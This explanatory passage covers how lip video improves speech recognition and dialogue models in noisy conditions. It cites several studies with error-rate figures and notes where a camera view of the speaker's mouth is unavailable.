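Video of the user's mouth can help because noise doesn't affect it, and the lips show some of the sounds that noise hides first. For example, a camera can record the lower lip touching the upper teeth for an *f*. Lips are less useful for telling "fifteen" from "fifty", since the tongue movement for the final *n* is mostly hidden.

In *Let's Go Real Talk* (2024), Park, Kim and colleagues built a dialogue model whose input tokens combine sound and lip movement. They reasoned that lip movements complement the sound, particularly in noisy places. They trained the model on studio conversations from 12 speakers.

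Later work measures how much video helps recognition in noise. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports the word error rates in the table, in percent, for Llama-AVSR, a recogniser built on an 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Sound only | Sound and lips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.95 |
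| 0 dB | 6.63 | 3.67 |
| −5 dB | 25.84 | 9.45 |
| −10 dB | 75.73 | 23.58 |
| −15 dB | 103.77 | 37.23 |

The model makes slightly fewer errors with video at −10 dB than without it at −5 dB, so here seeing the speaker's lips helps as much as raising the signal-to-noise ratio by a little over 5 dB. This may overstate the benefit of video, because the sound-only scores come from a model that normally receives both sound and video. On a less familiar set of recordings, video still cut the error rate at −5 dB from 41.1% to 19.4%.

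Godiva and colleagues use lip video to repair the tokens that reach Moshi, without retraining Moshi. With competing speakers at 0 dB, the repair raised the share of main tokens that matched those for clean speech from 5% to 67%. Moshi's replies improved much less, with GPT-4o's average rating of their coherence rising from 1.42 to 1.91.

The repair does harm when the speech is already clean. Only 77% of the repaired tokens then matched the originals, and only 44% did on an unfamiliar collection of videos. A changed token doesn't always change the word, but it would be safest to switch the repair off when the sound is good. The system also waits for 160 milliseconds of future video and sound, which adds a noticeable delay to a live conversation.

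Video can help an extractor output silence when the user isn't speaking. *Dialogue-Based Streaming Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with Predictive Dialogue Information* (2026) describes an extractor that also uses the conversation so far to predict when the user will speak. With this prediction, it correctly suppressed an unrelated bystander 5.4 percentage points more often.

All of these methods need a view of the user's mouth. A laptop or a shop kiosk can provide one, but the courier company's phone agent receives only sound, and the camera on smart glasses usually points away from the wearer's face.
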